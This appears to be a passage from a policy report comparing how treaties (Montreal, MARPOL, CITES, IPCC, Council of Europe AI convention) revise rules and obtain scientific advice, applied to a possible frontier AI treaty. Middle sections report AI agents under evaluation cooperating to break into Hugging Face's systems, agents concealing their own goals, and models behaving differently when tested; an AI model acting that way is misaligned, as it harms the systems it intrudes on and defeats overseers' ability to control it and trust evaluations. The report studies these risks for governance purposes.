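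Gao (2026) reports in *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* that the IMO's Secretary-General, Arsenio Dominguez, preferred not to force a vote because members still had to write guidelines and set up checks on fuels together, and he thought a divisive decision would make that harder. He has a point, since ships fly the flags of many countries and each government enforces the rules on its own fleet. But Tonga's delegation warned that the outline only postponed the main disputes to the next session. The United States has continued to oppose tacit acceptance for a measure of this size (Shipping Telegraph, *US wants IMO to scrap Net-Zero Framework after formal submission*).

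### What speed depends on besides the rule

Both time columns in the table run from a formal proposal to the date the change takes effect. The legal minimum assumes that no party objects and that a meeting falls at the right time.

| Procedure | Vote needed | Shortest legal time | Observed time | Opt-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal adjustment | Consensus, or two-thirds with majorities of both groups | 12 months | 14 months for HCFCs (2007–08) | None |
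| Montreal amendment | Consensus or two-thirds, then ratification by about 20 states | 9 months | Almost 10 years for HFCs | A state does not ratify |
| Chemical weapons schedules | No objection to the council's recommendation; otherwise consensus or two-thirds | 9 months | 20 months for Novichoks | None |
| CITES listing | Two-thirds | 8 months | 8 months for rosewood | Reservation within 90 days |
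| Stockholm listing | Consensus or three-quarters | 18 months, plus expert review | 61 months for PFOS | Objection within a year |
| MARPOL amendment | Two-thirds | 22 months | 22 months for fuel reporting; at least 44 for the Net-Zero Framework | Refusal before it takes effect |
| Rotterdam listing | Consensus only | Set by the conference | Chrysotile blocked since 2006 | None |

The ozone adjustments show that treaty conferences need not be slow. Over nearly 30 years, governments repeatedly made binding changes within about 15 months of a proposal. The shipping record before and after tacit acceptance also shows that a better procedure can remove years of delay.

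None of these treaties, however, combines majority voting, a wide scope and no right to opt out. The ozone parties can bind a minority, but only on chemicals already in the annexes. The chemical weapons parties can do so only on technical matters. Changes under CITES and MARPOL can cover broader subjects, but a state can refuse them. The Rotterdam parties cannot opt out, but each has a veto. Governments seem willing to give up one or two of the three protections (a veto, a narrow scope and the right to opt out) but not all of them, so an AI treaty that required them to give up all three would have no precedent among these treaties.

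Within those limits, the quick changes happened under similar conditions. Somebody made a formal proposal soon after the need became clear, and a meeting was due soon. The countries that would lose from the change were few, had a substitute to sell, or received money or extra time. No powerful government cared enough to punish others for voting yes. The Net-Zero Framework failed mainly because it did not meet this last condition. Voting rules that keep one state from blocking a text do not prevent it from threatening other governments' trade.

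A small number of companies build the most capable AI systems, just as a small number made CFCs, but it is less certain that AI companies would have substitutes to sell. If they could sell equally useful systems that passed a stricter safety test, they might accept the test, as chemical companies accepted the end of CFCs, and might even welcome a rule that held back less careful competitors. A lower cap on training computation would leave them without a substitute if customers were paying for greater capability. Even if the parties used the same adjustment clause for both changes, only the stricter test might take effect on time.

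## Whether scientific advice reaches the conference in time

The parties to the ozone treaty could phase out CFCs earlier than planned partly because engineers had told them which uses already had substitutes. Governments revising an AI rule would need comparable advice on what current systems can do, how dangerous they are and which products a lower threshold would prohibit. If experts took years to write that advice, the parties could end up basing their revisions on out-of-date information, even with an excellent adjustment procedure.

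The expert bodies that advise on ozone, climate and tobacco differ widely in who appoints them, whether governments approve what they write, how long they take, and whether a conference of the parties (COP) has to respond.

### Ozone: engineers who answer set questions

Article 6 of the Montreal Protocol requires the parties to reassess the treaty's limits at least every four years, using scientific, environmental, technical and economic information, and to convene panels of experts beforehand. The three panels cover the atmosphere, the effects of ozone loss on health and ecosystems, and technology and its costs. Governments nominate candidates, and the yearly meeting of the parties confirms the panels' leaders. Members serve in a personal capacity, and no government approves their text.

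The technology panel also reports every year and answers questions that the parties put to it in a decision. In November 2006 the parties asked what they would gain from ending HCFCs, the temporary replacements for CFCs, earlier than planned. Several governments circulated proposals the following March, a task force reported in August, and the parties adopted the faster phase-out in September. The new limits took effect in May 2008, 18 months after the question. The experts worked while governments were negotiating, so their report added little delay.

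Many members of the technology panel's committees are engineers from companies that make or use the chemicals. They know whether a substitute works on a production line, which diplomats and academic scientists usually do not. But an engineer whose employer sells a replacement has a reason to overstate how well it works, and one whose employer depends on the old chemical has a reason to understate it. Putting both on a committee helps only if their companies want different things.

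An AI conference could ask similarly narrow questions, such as how many weeks a developer needs to run a particular safety test. Companies with strong safety teams might correct rivals who exaggerated the time required. The conference could also ask how far a compute cap must fall to hold capability constant for another year. Nearly every leading developer would gain from a higher cap, so the committee would need more members from outside the industry to answer that question.

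### Climate: governments that cannot agree on a deadline

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988, assesses published research on climate change. Its member governments agree on each report's outline, schedule and budget. According to the IPCC's *Preparing Reports*, governments and observer organisations nominate experts, and the bureau of the relevant working group selects the authors. Other experts review the first draft. Experts and governments then review a second draft and a short summary for policymakers, and governments comment again on the final version of the summary.

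Member governments must also endorse the result. They accept the full chapters as a whole but approve the summary line by line, in a session with the authors, who make sure that any changes fit the chapters (IPCC 2024). Mach, Freeman and colleagues compared successive versions of these summaries and found that government review and approval generally made them longer, by at least 17 per cent. This suggests that diplomats do not mainly delete inconvenient findings, though the longer summaries could still be vaguer.

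The approval session lasts only a week or two. Drafting and review take most of the time, and in the current cycle governments have also argued at length about dates. The seventh cycle began in July 2023 and should end with a synthesis report in 2029, as Keating explains in *Q&A* (2026). Governments have not agreed when the three large reports before it should appear.

Many developed countries, small island states and the least developed countries want all three IPCC reports by 2028, in time to inform the second global stocktake, which ends at that year's climate conference. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya have resisted, as Basu reports in *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (2026). These five countries say more time would protect scientific rigour, ease the burden of reviewing drafts and let more countries take part. By October 2026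 governments had narrowed the choice to four timetables, which Bomzan lists in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (2026).

| Timetable | Climate science | Impacts and adaptation | Cutting emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

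Governments have been arguing about the schedule since January 2024, although no report's date differs by more than ten months between these timetables. Under all four, only the report on climate science would be out by the time the technical phase of the stocktake ends in June 2028, which limits what governments that want a faster schedule would gain. The other two reports could still reach ministers at the conference if they appeared by the autumn.

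The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, said in April 2026 that the reports could appear by the end of 2028 only if governments chose a timetable before the end of 2026. Governments met in Addis Ababa in October and failed for the sixth time to agree on one, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on that session. They resumed online in early December but put off the decision past Skea's deadline, to a meeting in Singapore in March 2027, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026).

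The argument about dates also affected the budget talks. Some countries opposed budget proposals because they thought these favoured a particular timetable, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the December session. Without an agreed budget, the secretariat could not have used even the money it already had. Governments eventually agreed on a partial budget for 2027, which Skea called a "severe compromise".

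That session partly supported the countries' concerns about participation. More than 30 African countries had warned that unreliable electricity and internet connections would make an online meeting difficult, and a negotiator from Chad said that fewer than ten managed to take part. But the secretariat called the online meeting only because the one in Addis Ababa had failed. The least developed countries, many of them African, are also among those asking for faster reports.

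When a report arrives, the COP need not act on it. The Paris Agreement requires the parties to carry out the stocktake in the light of the best available science, but they decide how much weight to give a report. In 2015 the parties asked for a report on 1.5°C of warming, and the IPCC published it in October 2018, after governments had approved the summary. At the Katowice climate talks two months later, Kuwait, Russia, Saudi Arabia and the United States blocked a text "welcoming" the report, as Meyer recounts in *Science Group Deeply Alarmed by Efforts to Downplay IPCC Special Report* (2018). Four countries could block the text because the conference decides by consensus. Its final decision welcomed only the report's "timely completion".

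### Tobacco: reports that the parties may "note"

The World Health Organization (WHO) supports the tobacco treaty with two expert bodies. The Study Group on Tobacco Product Regulation, appointed by the WHO's Director-General, reviews evidence and recommends policies. The Tobacco Laboratory Network, made up of government, university and independent laboratories, develops and checks methods of measuring what tobacco products contain and emit. Neither body's findings go to governments for approval, and the treaty's Conference of the Parties has no duty to act on them.

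The study group has taken firm positions. WHO told the parties that by January 2021 the group had recommended a ban on e-cigarettes that let users control the device's features and the liquid. Nearly five years later, the parties still had no common rule for e-cigarettes. In December 2024 the group discussed nine background papers. Its recommendations included banning cigarette filters, partly because smokers wrongly believe that filters make cigarettes much less harmful. A WHO FCTC paper for the 2025 session summarised this advice and invited the COP "to note" it. WHO expected to publish the group's full report only by November, the month of the session.

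Work on testing took longer. In 2016 the parties asked for a report on methods of measuring what e-cigarettes contain and emit. The WHO commissioned a paper, which the laboratory network discussed in February 2020. Laboratories could adapt the methods they used for cigarettes, but they first had to settle how to connect each device to a smoking machine, switch it on and imitate the way people puff on it. The WHO published the paper in 2023. The parties had their first chance to discuss it in person in February 2024, 87 months after they asked.

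Even when a testing method exists, governments may not use it. Laboratories can measure the contents of ordinary cigarettes, but WHO FCTC shows that by the end of 2024 only 82 WHO member states, or 42 per cent, required such tests.

### Whether slow science causes slow decisions

The ozone panels can answer a question within a year and the ozone parties often act quickly, while the IPCC takes about six years and the climate talks are slow. These two cases are not enough to conclude that slow science causes slow decisions.

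But the climate parties get current information from sources other than the IPCC. The UNFCCC's *Draft text on SBSTA 65 agenda item 3* (2026), from the talks in Antalya, put the average global temperature for January to September 2026 at 1.47°C above the pre-industrial level. Delegates had that figure six weeks after the period ended. The UN Environment Programme also tells them every year how far their plans fall short. Governments had this information when they failed to agree on the main text in Antalya, so a faster IPCC would probably not have changed the result.

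The parties to the tobacco treaty likewise had advice but kept asking for more. Some of those requests were reasonable, but a government can also ask for more research because it opposes a rule, and the other parties may find it hard to tell which kind of request they are getting.

The IPCC dispute suggests that slow decisions by governments can also delay scientific work. The bureau selected the authors in August 2025 and they are already drafting, but they do not know when they must finish because governments disagree about whether the reports should feed into the stocktake.

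Scientific review determines how fast a conference can act when the treaty requires that review first, as the Stockholm Convention did with the stain repellent PFOS. An AI treaty would face the same delay if it required a full scientific assessment before each change to a threshold. It could avoid most of the delay by asking its experts a narrow question and letting governments negotiate while the experts worked, as the parties to the Montreal Protocol did with HCFCs.

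### Two advisory bodies for AI

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report at the first AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. They wanted a shared account of what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how to reduce them. The report does not recommend policies. The British government chose the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as chair and provides the secretariat. About 30 countries, along with the EU, the UN and the OECD, nominate advisers who comment on drafts, but Bengio and the writers decide what the report says.

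An interim version of the International AI Safety Report came out in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The first full edition showed how difficult it would be for a yearly report to stay current. The writers finished on 5 December 2024. Fifteen days later OpenAI announced results for o3, a model that did much better than earlier ones on difficult tests of programming, mathematics and abstract reasoning, and the report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, added a note about it before publication. In October 2025 the team began issuing shorter "key updates" between editions. The first covered new capabilities and their implications for risk, and the second, six weeks later, covered technical safeguards and risk management.

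The UN General Assembly created a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposes them and the Assembly appoints them. The Assembly approved the appointments in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel must write a yearly summary of policy-relevant evidence without recommending policies, and it may also publish briefs on specific topics. Its mandate excludes military AI. Bengio co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, so he has a leading role in both bodies.

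The panel first met on 3 March 2026 and released a preliminary report on 1 July, covering seven areas from AI science to human rights. The report warns that by the time evidence is clear enough to guide policy, it may be too late to act, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). In September the panel published its first thematic brief, on AI agents that broke into another company's systems.

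The yearly summary goes to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the Assembly set up by the same resolution. The first Dialogue opened in Geneva five days after the preliminary report came out, so delegates had little time to study it. Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026) describes a two-day meeting of governments, technology companies, academics and civil society. The Dialogue ends with a summary by its co-chairs and cannot change rules. The second is due in New York in 2027, under new co-chairs who are now planning it. Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) recommends that the new co-chairs use the panel's work to guide their consultations and the meeting's structure.

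| Body | Who appoints it | Who approves its text | Time per report | Must a conference respond? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Bureau selects authors from nominations by governments and others | Governments, line by line for summaries | About six years per cycle | No |
| WHO tobacco study group | WHO Director-General | The group | About two years | No |
| Ozone panels | Parties confirm the leaders | The panels | Four years for full assessments; a year or less for questions | It must review its limits every four years but may reject the advice |
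| International AI Safety Report | British government chose the chair | The chair and writers | A year, with shorter updates | No conference exists |
| UN scientific panel on AI | General Assembly | The panel | A year, with briefs in between | The Dialogue receives the report but decides nothing |

Both AI bodies already work much faster than the IPCC, but neither has a conference with rules to revise. If states adopted an AI treaty, they could make the UN panel its adviser. The panel may not prescribe policy, so states would have to extend its mandate before it could recommend a threshold.

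### Whether negotiators should approve the advice

Governments may trust scientists more when the scientists work apart from negotiators, but may use their advice less. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes a similar tension in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations. He says governments want assessments that take account of political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible. He thinks bodies that fail to balance the two lose their authority.

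Whether treaty parties use scientific advice seems to depend less on whether governments approved the text than on whether the parties asked a specific question and had the power and the will to act on the answer. The ozone panels write without government approval, and the parties rely on them heavily. The tobacco study group also writes without approval, but the parties have mostly just noted its work. Governments approved every line of the summary of the IPCC's 1.5°C report, and four of them still would not welcome the report.

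Trust is harder to judge, because nobody has measured it in the same way across these bodies. Mach and colleagues write that line-by-line approval gives scientists and governments "joint ownership" of the findings. That may have limited the damage in Katowice, where governments argued over how to refer to the report, not over rewriting a summary they had already accepted. But government involvement does not guarantee trust, as the American vote against the UN panel's members shows. In the IPCC, countries that want a slower schedule say that timing the reports for the stocktake would politicise the science.

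Government approval would also be slow for AI. The UN panel was able to publish its September brief about two months after the incident it examined because no government had to agree to the wording. If 190 delegations had to approve such a brief line by line, they would first have to arrange a meeting, and any of them could delay a finding about its own companies.

The parties to an AI treaty could instead agree on the question and the deadline, leave the answer to the experts, and promise in the treaty to vote on any recommendation within, say, 90 days. They could still reject it, but they could not simply note it and postpone the item to another session. None of the five bodies in the table has such a guarantee.

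### Evidence that companies hold

Atmospheric scientists can sample the air without a chemical company's permission. In 2018, US government researchers used such samples to show that CFC-11 emissions had been rising for several years, although parties had reported that production had stopped. Other researchers then traced much of the increase to eastern China. By contrast, much of the best evidence about frontier AI is in companies' internal test results and records of what unreleased systems did, which outsiders see only when the companies choose or are required to share them.

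In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The public learned the details in stages. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that the agents had been communicating and cooperating before the attack, which was known by mid-August. By then, members of Congress were demanding urgent action to find out what had happened.

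The brief from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), followed on 21 September. The panel said the incident combined a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it, in a real system. It attributed the incident more immediately to people overlooking basic cybersecurity, but was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they are doing. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it warned that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could control more capable agents.

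The brief shows that an international panel can assess a new danger in about two months. It is weaker evidence that the panel could do so whenever needed, because the panel's mandate is to assess existing research and it has no right to demand a company's records. If OpenAI had kept the incident secret and Hugging Face had not noticed it, the panel would have had nothing to assess.

Governments can also withhold evidence. Hiscott and colleagues reported that in August the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier AI but did not publish it. A conference would struggle to agree on a capability threshold based on a test that only one party had seen. There are good reasons for some secrecy, because a published test for dangerous biological or hacking skills could help people who want to misuse those skills, and developers could train their models to pass it. A treaty could limit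 access to a small group of vetted experts, but then most governments would have to take the results on trust.

Tests also go out of date, because once models solve nearly every task in a test, researchers can no longer use it to tell which model is more capable. The second edition of the International AI Safety Report also warned that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over. If time horizons keep growing at the rate METR reported, they will lengthen about tenfold between one yearly report and the next. The tobacco laboratories needed years to adapt their methods to e-cigarettes, even though they knew they were still looking for nicotine and a fairly stable list of toxic substances.

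A treaty could require developers to report serious incidents to its panel within days, preserve the records and let panel members test models before release. The panel would also need to keep writing new tests. Like MIRI's proposed technical body, it would probably have to recruit from the companies it oversaw. The parties would therefore need rules on panel members' financial interests at least as strict as those for the engineers on the ozone panels.

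## Whether the leading AI states would join and accept revisions

Even with excellent advice and a quick procedure, a treaty would achieve little without the countries where companies build frontier AI. Most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, so the US and Chinese governments would have to join and then let a conference of the parties (COP) change the rules they had agreed to. The evidence so far on whether they would do so comes from one AI treaty, one long negotiation on AI weapons and several political statements from 2026.

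### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe opened its framework convention on AI for signature on 5 September 2024. Two years later it had 21 signatories, including the United States, Canada and Japan, according to the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026). The EU became the first party in May 2026, and the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* still showed no other ratification in late October. China took no part in the negotiations and has not signed.

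The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from the organisation's member states. Once it has them, three months must pass, and it takes effect on the first day of the following month. If the last of the four missing ratifications arrived on 15 January 2027, it would take effect on 1 May. The conference of the parties cannot meet until the convention takes effect.

The EU gave up little by going first. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, explains that EU officials expected compliance with the EU's AI Act to satisfy the convention. Other governments have not yet found the convention attractive enough to ratify, even though its duties are modest.

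The duties are modest because negotiators cared more about attracting many countries than about writing precise rules. American officials said from the start that they could accept binding rules only on the public sector's use of AI, and Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom backed them. The EU wanted the convention to cover private companies unless a state opted out. The American position largely prevailed, although each party must declare how it will deal with companies. Norway declared that it would apply the convention's main obligations to companies, while Ukraine promised "other appropriate measures".

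The United States wanted the treaty to cover national security more fully than the EU did. Hoxtell reports that American officials wanted to include security uses of AI so that governments with poor human rights records, such as China's, could not join without accepting limits on those uses. But the EU's member states had not authorised the European Commission to negotiate on national security, and the Americans conceded.

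The Council of Europe's convention (2024) therefore leaves out much of what a frontier AI treaty would need to cover. It excludes national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The convention would not apply to an army deploying a dangerous model, or normally to a company training one. Parties must still exchange information "as appropriate" about significant risks, including those found in research.

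### How the convention would change

A party that wanted the convention to cover models still in development would send an amendment to the Secretary General of the Council of Europe, who would circulate it. The COP would give an opinion to the Committee of Ministers, on which the Council's 46 member states sit. If the committee approved the amendment, it would take effect 30 days after all parties to the convention had accepted it.

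An amendment to the Council of Europe's convention takes effect only after every party has accepted it. The United States has no vote in the Committee of Ministers, but if it ratified the convention, it could block any amendment by declining to accept it, as could a party as small as San Marino. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste has a less strict rule. Its export ban took effect once three-quarters of the states that were parties when the ban was adopted had ratified it, and it applied only to states that had ratified it.

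The rule also becomes harder to satisfy as membership grows. Imagine that each party has a 95 per cent chance of accepting an amendment within three years, and that each decides independently. With *n* parties, the chance that all accept in time is:

0.95ⁿ

If each party independently had a 95 per cent chance of accepting a revision, the chance that all would accept it would be 34 per cent with 21 parties and 9 per cent with 46. Real governments influence one another, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show that revisions become harder to adopt as membership grows if every member has a veto.

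Some changes could be much quicker. The Secretary General can call the conference whenever necessary, and must do so if a majority of parties ask, so parties would not have to wait for a fixed date. The conference can make recommendations on how to interpret the convention. A party can amend its declaration on private companies at any time, without a vote. A government that began by exempting most companies could cover them later, though it could also loosen its approach.

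The convention may not need many amendments. Its definition of an AI system covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. Similarly general wording helped Canfil's lawyers apply old rules to new technology. Hoxtell thinks the convention's broad principles should help it stay relevant as technology changes. But it contains no compute threshold, capability threshold or testing standard for frontier models, so its conference could discuss a dangerous new capability within weeks and still have no specific limit to lower.

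The parties also could not easily bring in China, one of the two most important states outside the convention. Once the convention is in force, a non-European state that did not help negotiate it can join only if every existing party consents to inviting it. A convention designed for like-minded democracies was probably easier to agree on, but it lets any one of them keep China out.

### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

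The United States and China both take part in talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. Governments have discussed these weapons for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention's consensus rule had earlier led supporters of a cluster munitions ban to negotiate elsewhere.

In October 2026 seven countries, including Brazil, Ireland and Mexico, proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, suggested a slower schedule of 15 days a year in 2027 and 2028 (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution that Løvold presents as evidence of broad support for controls on AI weapons.

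The convention's 128 parties met in Geneva the following month and talked until the early hours of 21 November before agreeing that a group of government experts would develop an international instrument in 2027 and 2028. They did not decide whether it would be binding. The experts will recommend a binding protocol or a voluntary framework when they finish drafting.

Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the compromise to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia. The United States favoured voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing humanitarian law covers these weapons. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, holds Russia responsible for blocking formal negotiations. Under the consensus rule, either country's objection was enough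 to prevent a treaty mandate.

Halfway through the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 governments in favour of a treaty (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). If all 98 were parties to the convention and voted for a negotiating mandate, they would have met even a three-quarters requirement, which is 96 votes out of 128. A vote could therefore have started treaty negotiations in November. The United States and Russia could still have refused to accept the treaty, because protocols under this convention bind only the states that join them.

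Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the result a "significant step forward". Governments moved from discussing whether rules were needed to drafting some, and they set an end date. But they postponed the main dispute for two years, and the International Committee of the Red Cross said it regretted the failure to agree on a clear mandate for binding rules. The convention's last protocol, on unexploded munitions left behind by war, was adopted in 2003 and took effect three years later. If states adopted one on autonomous weapons at the end of 2028 and ratified it at that pace, it would bind its first members in late 2031.

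These weapons are a particularly hard subject for a treaty because the armies that can build them expect to need them. Governments would find a safety test for a commercial chatbot less threatening. But many frontier models also have military uses, and governments would consider those uses when evaluating a compute threshold.

### Who signed what in 2026

No government took on a binding duty under any of the main political statements on frontier AI in the autumn of 2026.

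| Initiative | Who supports it | What it offers | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord, 29 September | Trump administration and AI companies | Internal safety teams and outside audits | Voluntary |
| Paris Call, 9 November | France, Canada and other countries; OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents | None |
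| US–China talks, September and November | The two governments | A dialogue, a channel for AI incidents and unspecified "joint guardrails" | None announced |
| Guterres's call, 23 November | UN Secretary-General, at a summit he co-hosted with Barbados | Talks on a global risk management framework | None |

In Bridgetown, Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework with shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, transparency, and independent oversight of advanced models, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). He asked states to develop it within a year, but his term ends in December 2026, so his successor will have to hold them to that deadline. The Council of Europe's governments, which agreed on much more, took 23 months from authorising negotiations to adopting their convention.

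Many countries might welcome a UN process. Guterres said 111 of the countries at July's Global Dialogue on AI Governance had never taken part in an AI discussion. Their support could make a framework more legitimate, but few of them could supply the computing power, companies or test results it would regulate. The summit's Call to Action mostly asked governments, businesses and foundations to invest in AI capacity in poorer countries, Xinhua reported.

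Six countries and ten companies, including leading ones, signed the Paris Call on 9 November, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not. Two weeks later, President Emmanuel Macron of France put the total at 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. The signers set no deadlines or common limits on risk, so a conference would have nothing to enforce and very little to revise.

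The White House accord has firmer dates. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form safety teams and hire auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. The companies would have auditors about three months after the signing, while a Montreal adjustment requires twice that much notice before the parties can discuss it.

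That speed was possible because one government dealt with a few companies in its own market and needed no foreign state's agreement. But the commitments are voluntary, and a later administration could drop them. The Trump administration has already rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, which had shaped the American position on the Council of Europe's convention.

The United States and China are the governments whose consent matters most. In September 2026 they announced a bilateral dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke notes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without details, while China said in its account that AI must remain under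 human control.

The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, went further and said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America, in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks. Without a text, neither government can easily show that the other has broken a promise, and no one can propose an amendment. The incident channel may be more useful, since a shared record of accidents would give the two governments evidence for a later rule.

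### Whether great powers accept changes they cannot veto

The simplest explanation for this record is that powerful governments refuse to let others change their obligations. The history of nuclear treaties supports this. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963, and Article II gives each of them a veto over amendments. When many other parties wanted to extend the ban to underground tests in 1991, the United States made clear that it would block the change. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty gives a similar veto to the five nuclear powers it recognises, and its parties have never amended it.

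The United States, Russia and China all belong to the Montreal Protocol and the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which a two-thirds majority can change certain duties against their wishes. When Russia objected to the first proposal to control Novichok nerve agents under the Chemical Weapons Convention, it could only delay the proposal. In both treaties, these governments accepted outside control over a narrow list of chemicals for a purpose they already shared, but none of them has accepted such control over a technology that they expect to decide their economic and military position.

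The United States also has trouble joining treaties, because ratification normally needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. It signed but never ratified the conventions described in earlier sections on hazardous waste, hazardous chemicals, persistent pollutants and tobacco. China joined all four. The pollutants treaty, the Stockholm Convention, stalled in Congress partly because legislators could not agree on how American regulators should treat chemicals that the conference added later. The power to revise the treaty was therefore an obstacle to joining, even though states can accept new listings one at a time.

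American courts may also refuse to apply a conference's decisions. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (2006), a federal appeals court held that a decision by the parties to the Montreal Protocol on methyl bromide exemptions was a political commitment and not law that an American court could enforce. The judges thought that reading it as law would raise constitutional doubts about giving legislative power to an international body.

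Congress can reduce this difficulty by legislating in advance. The Clean Air Act, as amended in 1990, requires the Environmental Protection Agency to speed up the national phase-out of a substance if the Montreal parties adopt a faster schedule. An AI law could require a US agency to apply any new threshold that the treaty's conference or council adopted within bounds set by Congress. Legislators would then vote once on the bounds instead of on each revision. Without such a law, a change could bind the United States internationally while American companies still faced the old limit.

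A more hopeful explanation of the same record is that governments are not yet frightened enough, and that rising risk will change what they want. The 1963 test ban came ten months after the Cuban missile crisis. In 2026, the United States and China announced their dialogue and incident channel two months after AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. The break-in may have prompted the agreement, but the timing is not proof, since the two governments were also negotiating over trade and other matters.

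Fear can also work against a treaty. If AI looked decisive in war, a government might conclude that falling behind was more dangerous than an accident. Guterres said in Bridgetown that the capacity to turn AI into weapons is concentrated in two countries. Those two would have to give up the most, and each would worry that the other was cheating.

The test ban suggests that both explanations may be correct. The missile crisis helped persuade governments to accept a limit, but they kept their veto over changes to it. A serious AI accident could likewise bring the United States and China into a treaty but leave both unwilling to be outvoted on a compute threshold. They would then probably insist on something like MIRI's two-member council, despite its risk of deadlock.

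If accidents did make the leading AI states more willing to join a treaty and accept revisions, they would be most willing soon after one. A treaty written then could include a power to tighten limits by vote, as the Montreal Protocol did. If its drafters left revision for later, the fear might have passed by then, and companies might have built new products around the existing rules.

### What would make joining worthwhile

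Governments join treaties for reasons other than fear, and a treaty can make staying out expensive. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with non-members, and every UN member state eventually joined. The trade restrictions were probably only part of the reason, because the protocol also paid developing countries to comply and helped create substitutes.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a clearer example of trade pressure encouraging the United States to join a treaty. It restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that have not joined, including some chemicals that ordinary industry uses. American chemical companies stood to lose export sales and lobbied for ratification. The Senate approved the convention in April 1997, five days before it took effect. Similar pressure has not persuaded North Korea, Egypt or Israel to join, as they have stronger security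 reasons to stay out.

Important outsiders can also get such restrictions lifted. India never joined the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, and for decades its nuclear industry had little access to foreign fuel and reactors. In 2008 the main supplier countries gave it an exemption, largely because the United States wanted a closer partnership. France and China, which the treaty recognised as nuclear powers, joined only in 1992, 24 years after it opened for signature. If an AI treaty's most important members took that long to join, most of the development it was meant to control would happen before they did.

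The obvious trade measure for an AI treaty is to sell advanced chips only to members. Few companies can make the best chips or the machines that produce them, so members could check most of the supply. This rule would put pressure on countries that import chips, but much less on the United States, whose companies design many of them. China would have reason to see the rule as an extension of existing American export controls, unless joining gave it reliable access to chips it could not buy otherwise.

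Countries that buy AI services could press companies directly. Macron argued that accepting the principles of the Paris Call should be a condition of access to markets. allAfrica reported that Barbados' prime minister, Mia Mottley, wanted the power to cut off a company's models in an emergency to be "a condition of the sale". Neither would require the US Senate to ratify anything. A large group of buyers could agree on a safety test and update it among themselves, and American and Chinese companies would have to follow the new version to keep their customers.

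The effect would depend on how much the rule cost companies. Suppose a company earned $100 billion a year, a quarter of it in countries that required the test. If passing cost $1 billion, the company would comply to protect $25 billion in sales. But if those countries instead barred it from training any model above a lower cap, customers elsewhere might move to rivals with more capable models. If that lost the company $30 billion in other markets, it would do better to leave the countries that imposed the cap.

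Market access therefore gives buyers more power over testing and incident reporting than over how capable a model may become. It would also have little effect on models that a company used only internally or sold only to its own government. Governments that host the companies could also retaliate, as the US government did when it threatened sanctions against supporters of the carbon price on shipping. Barbados could not withstand such threats alone, but a group that included the EU, Japan and India might, if its members agreed before the next update to keep applying the test when threatened.

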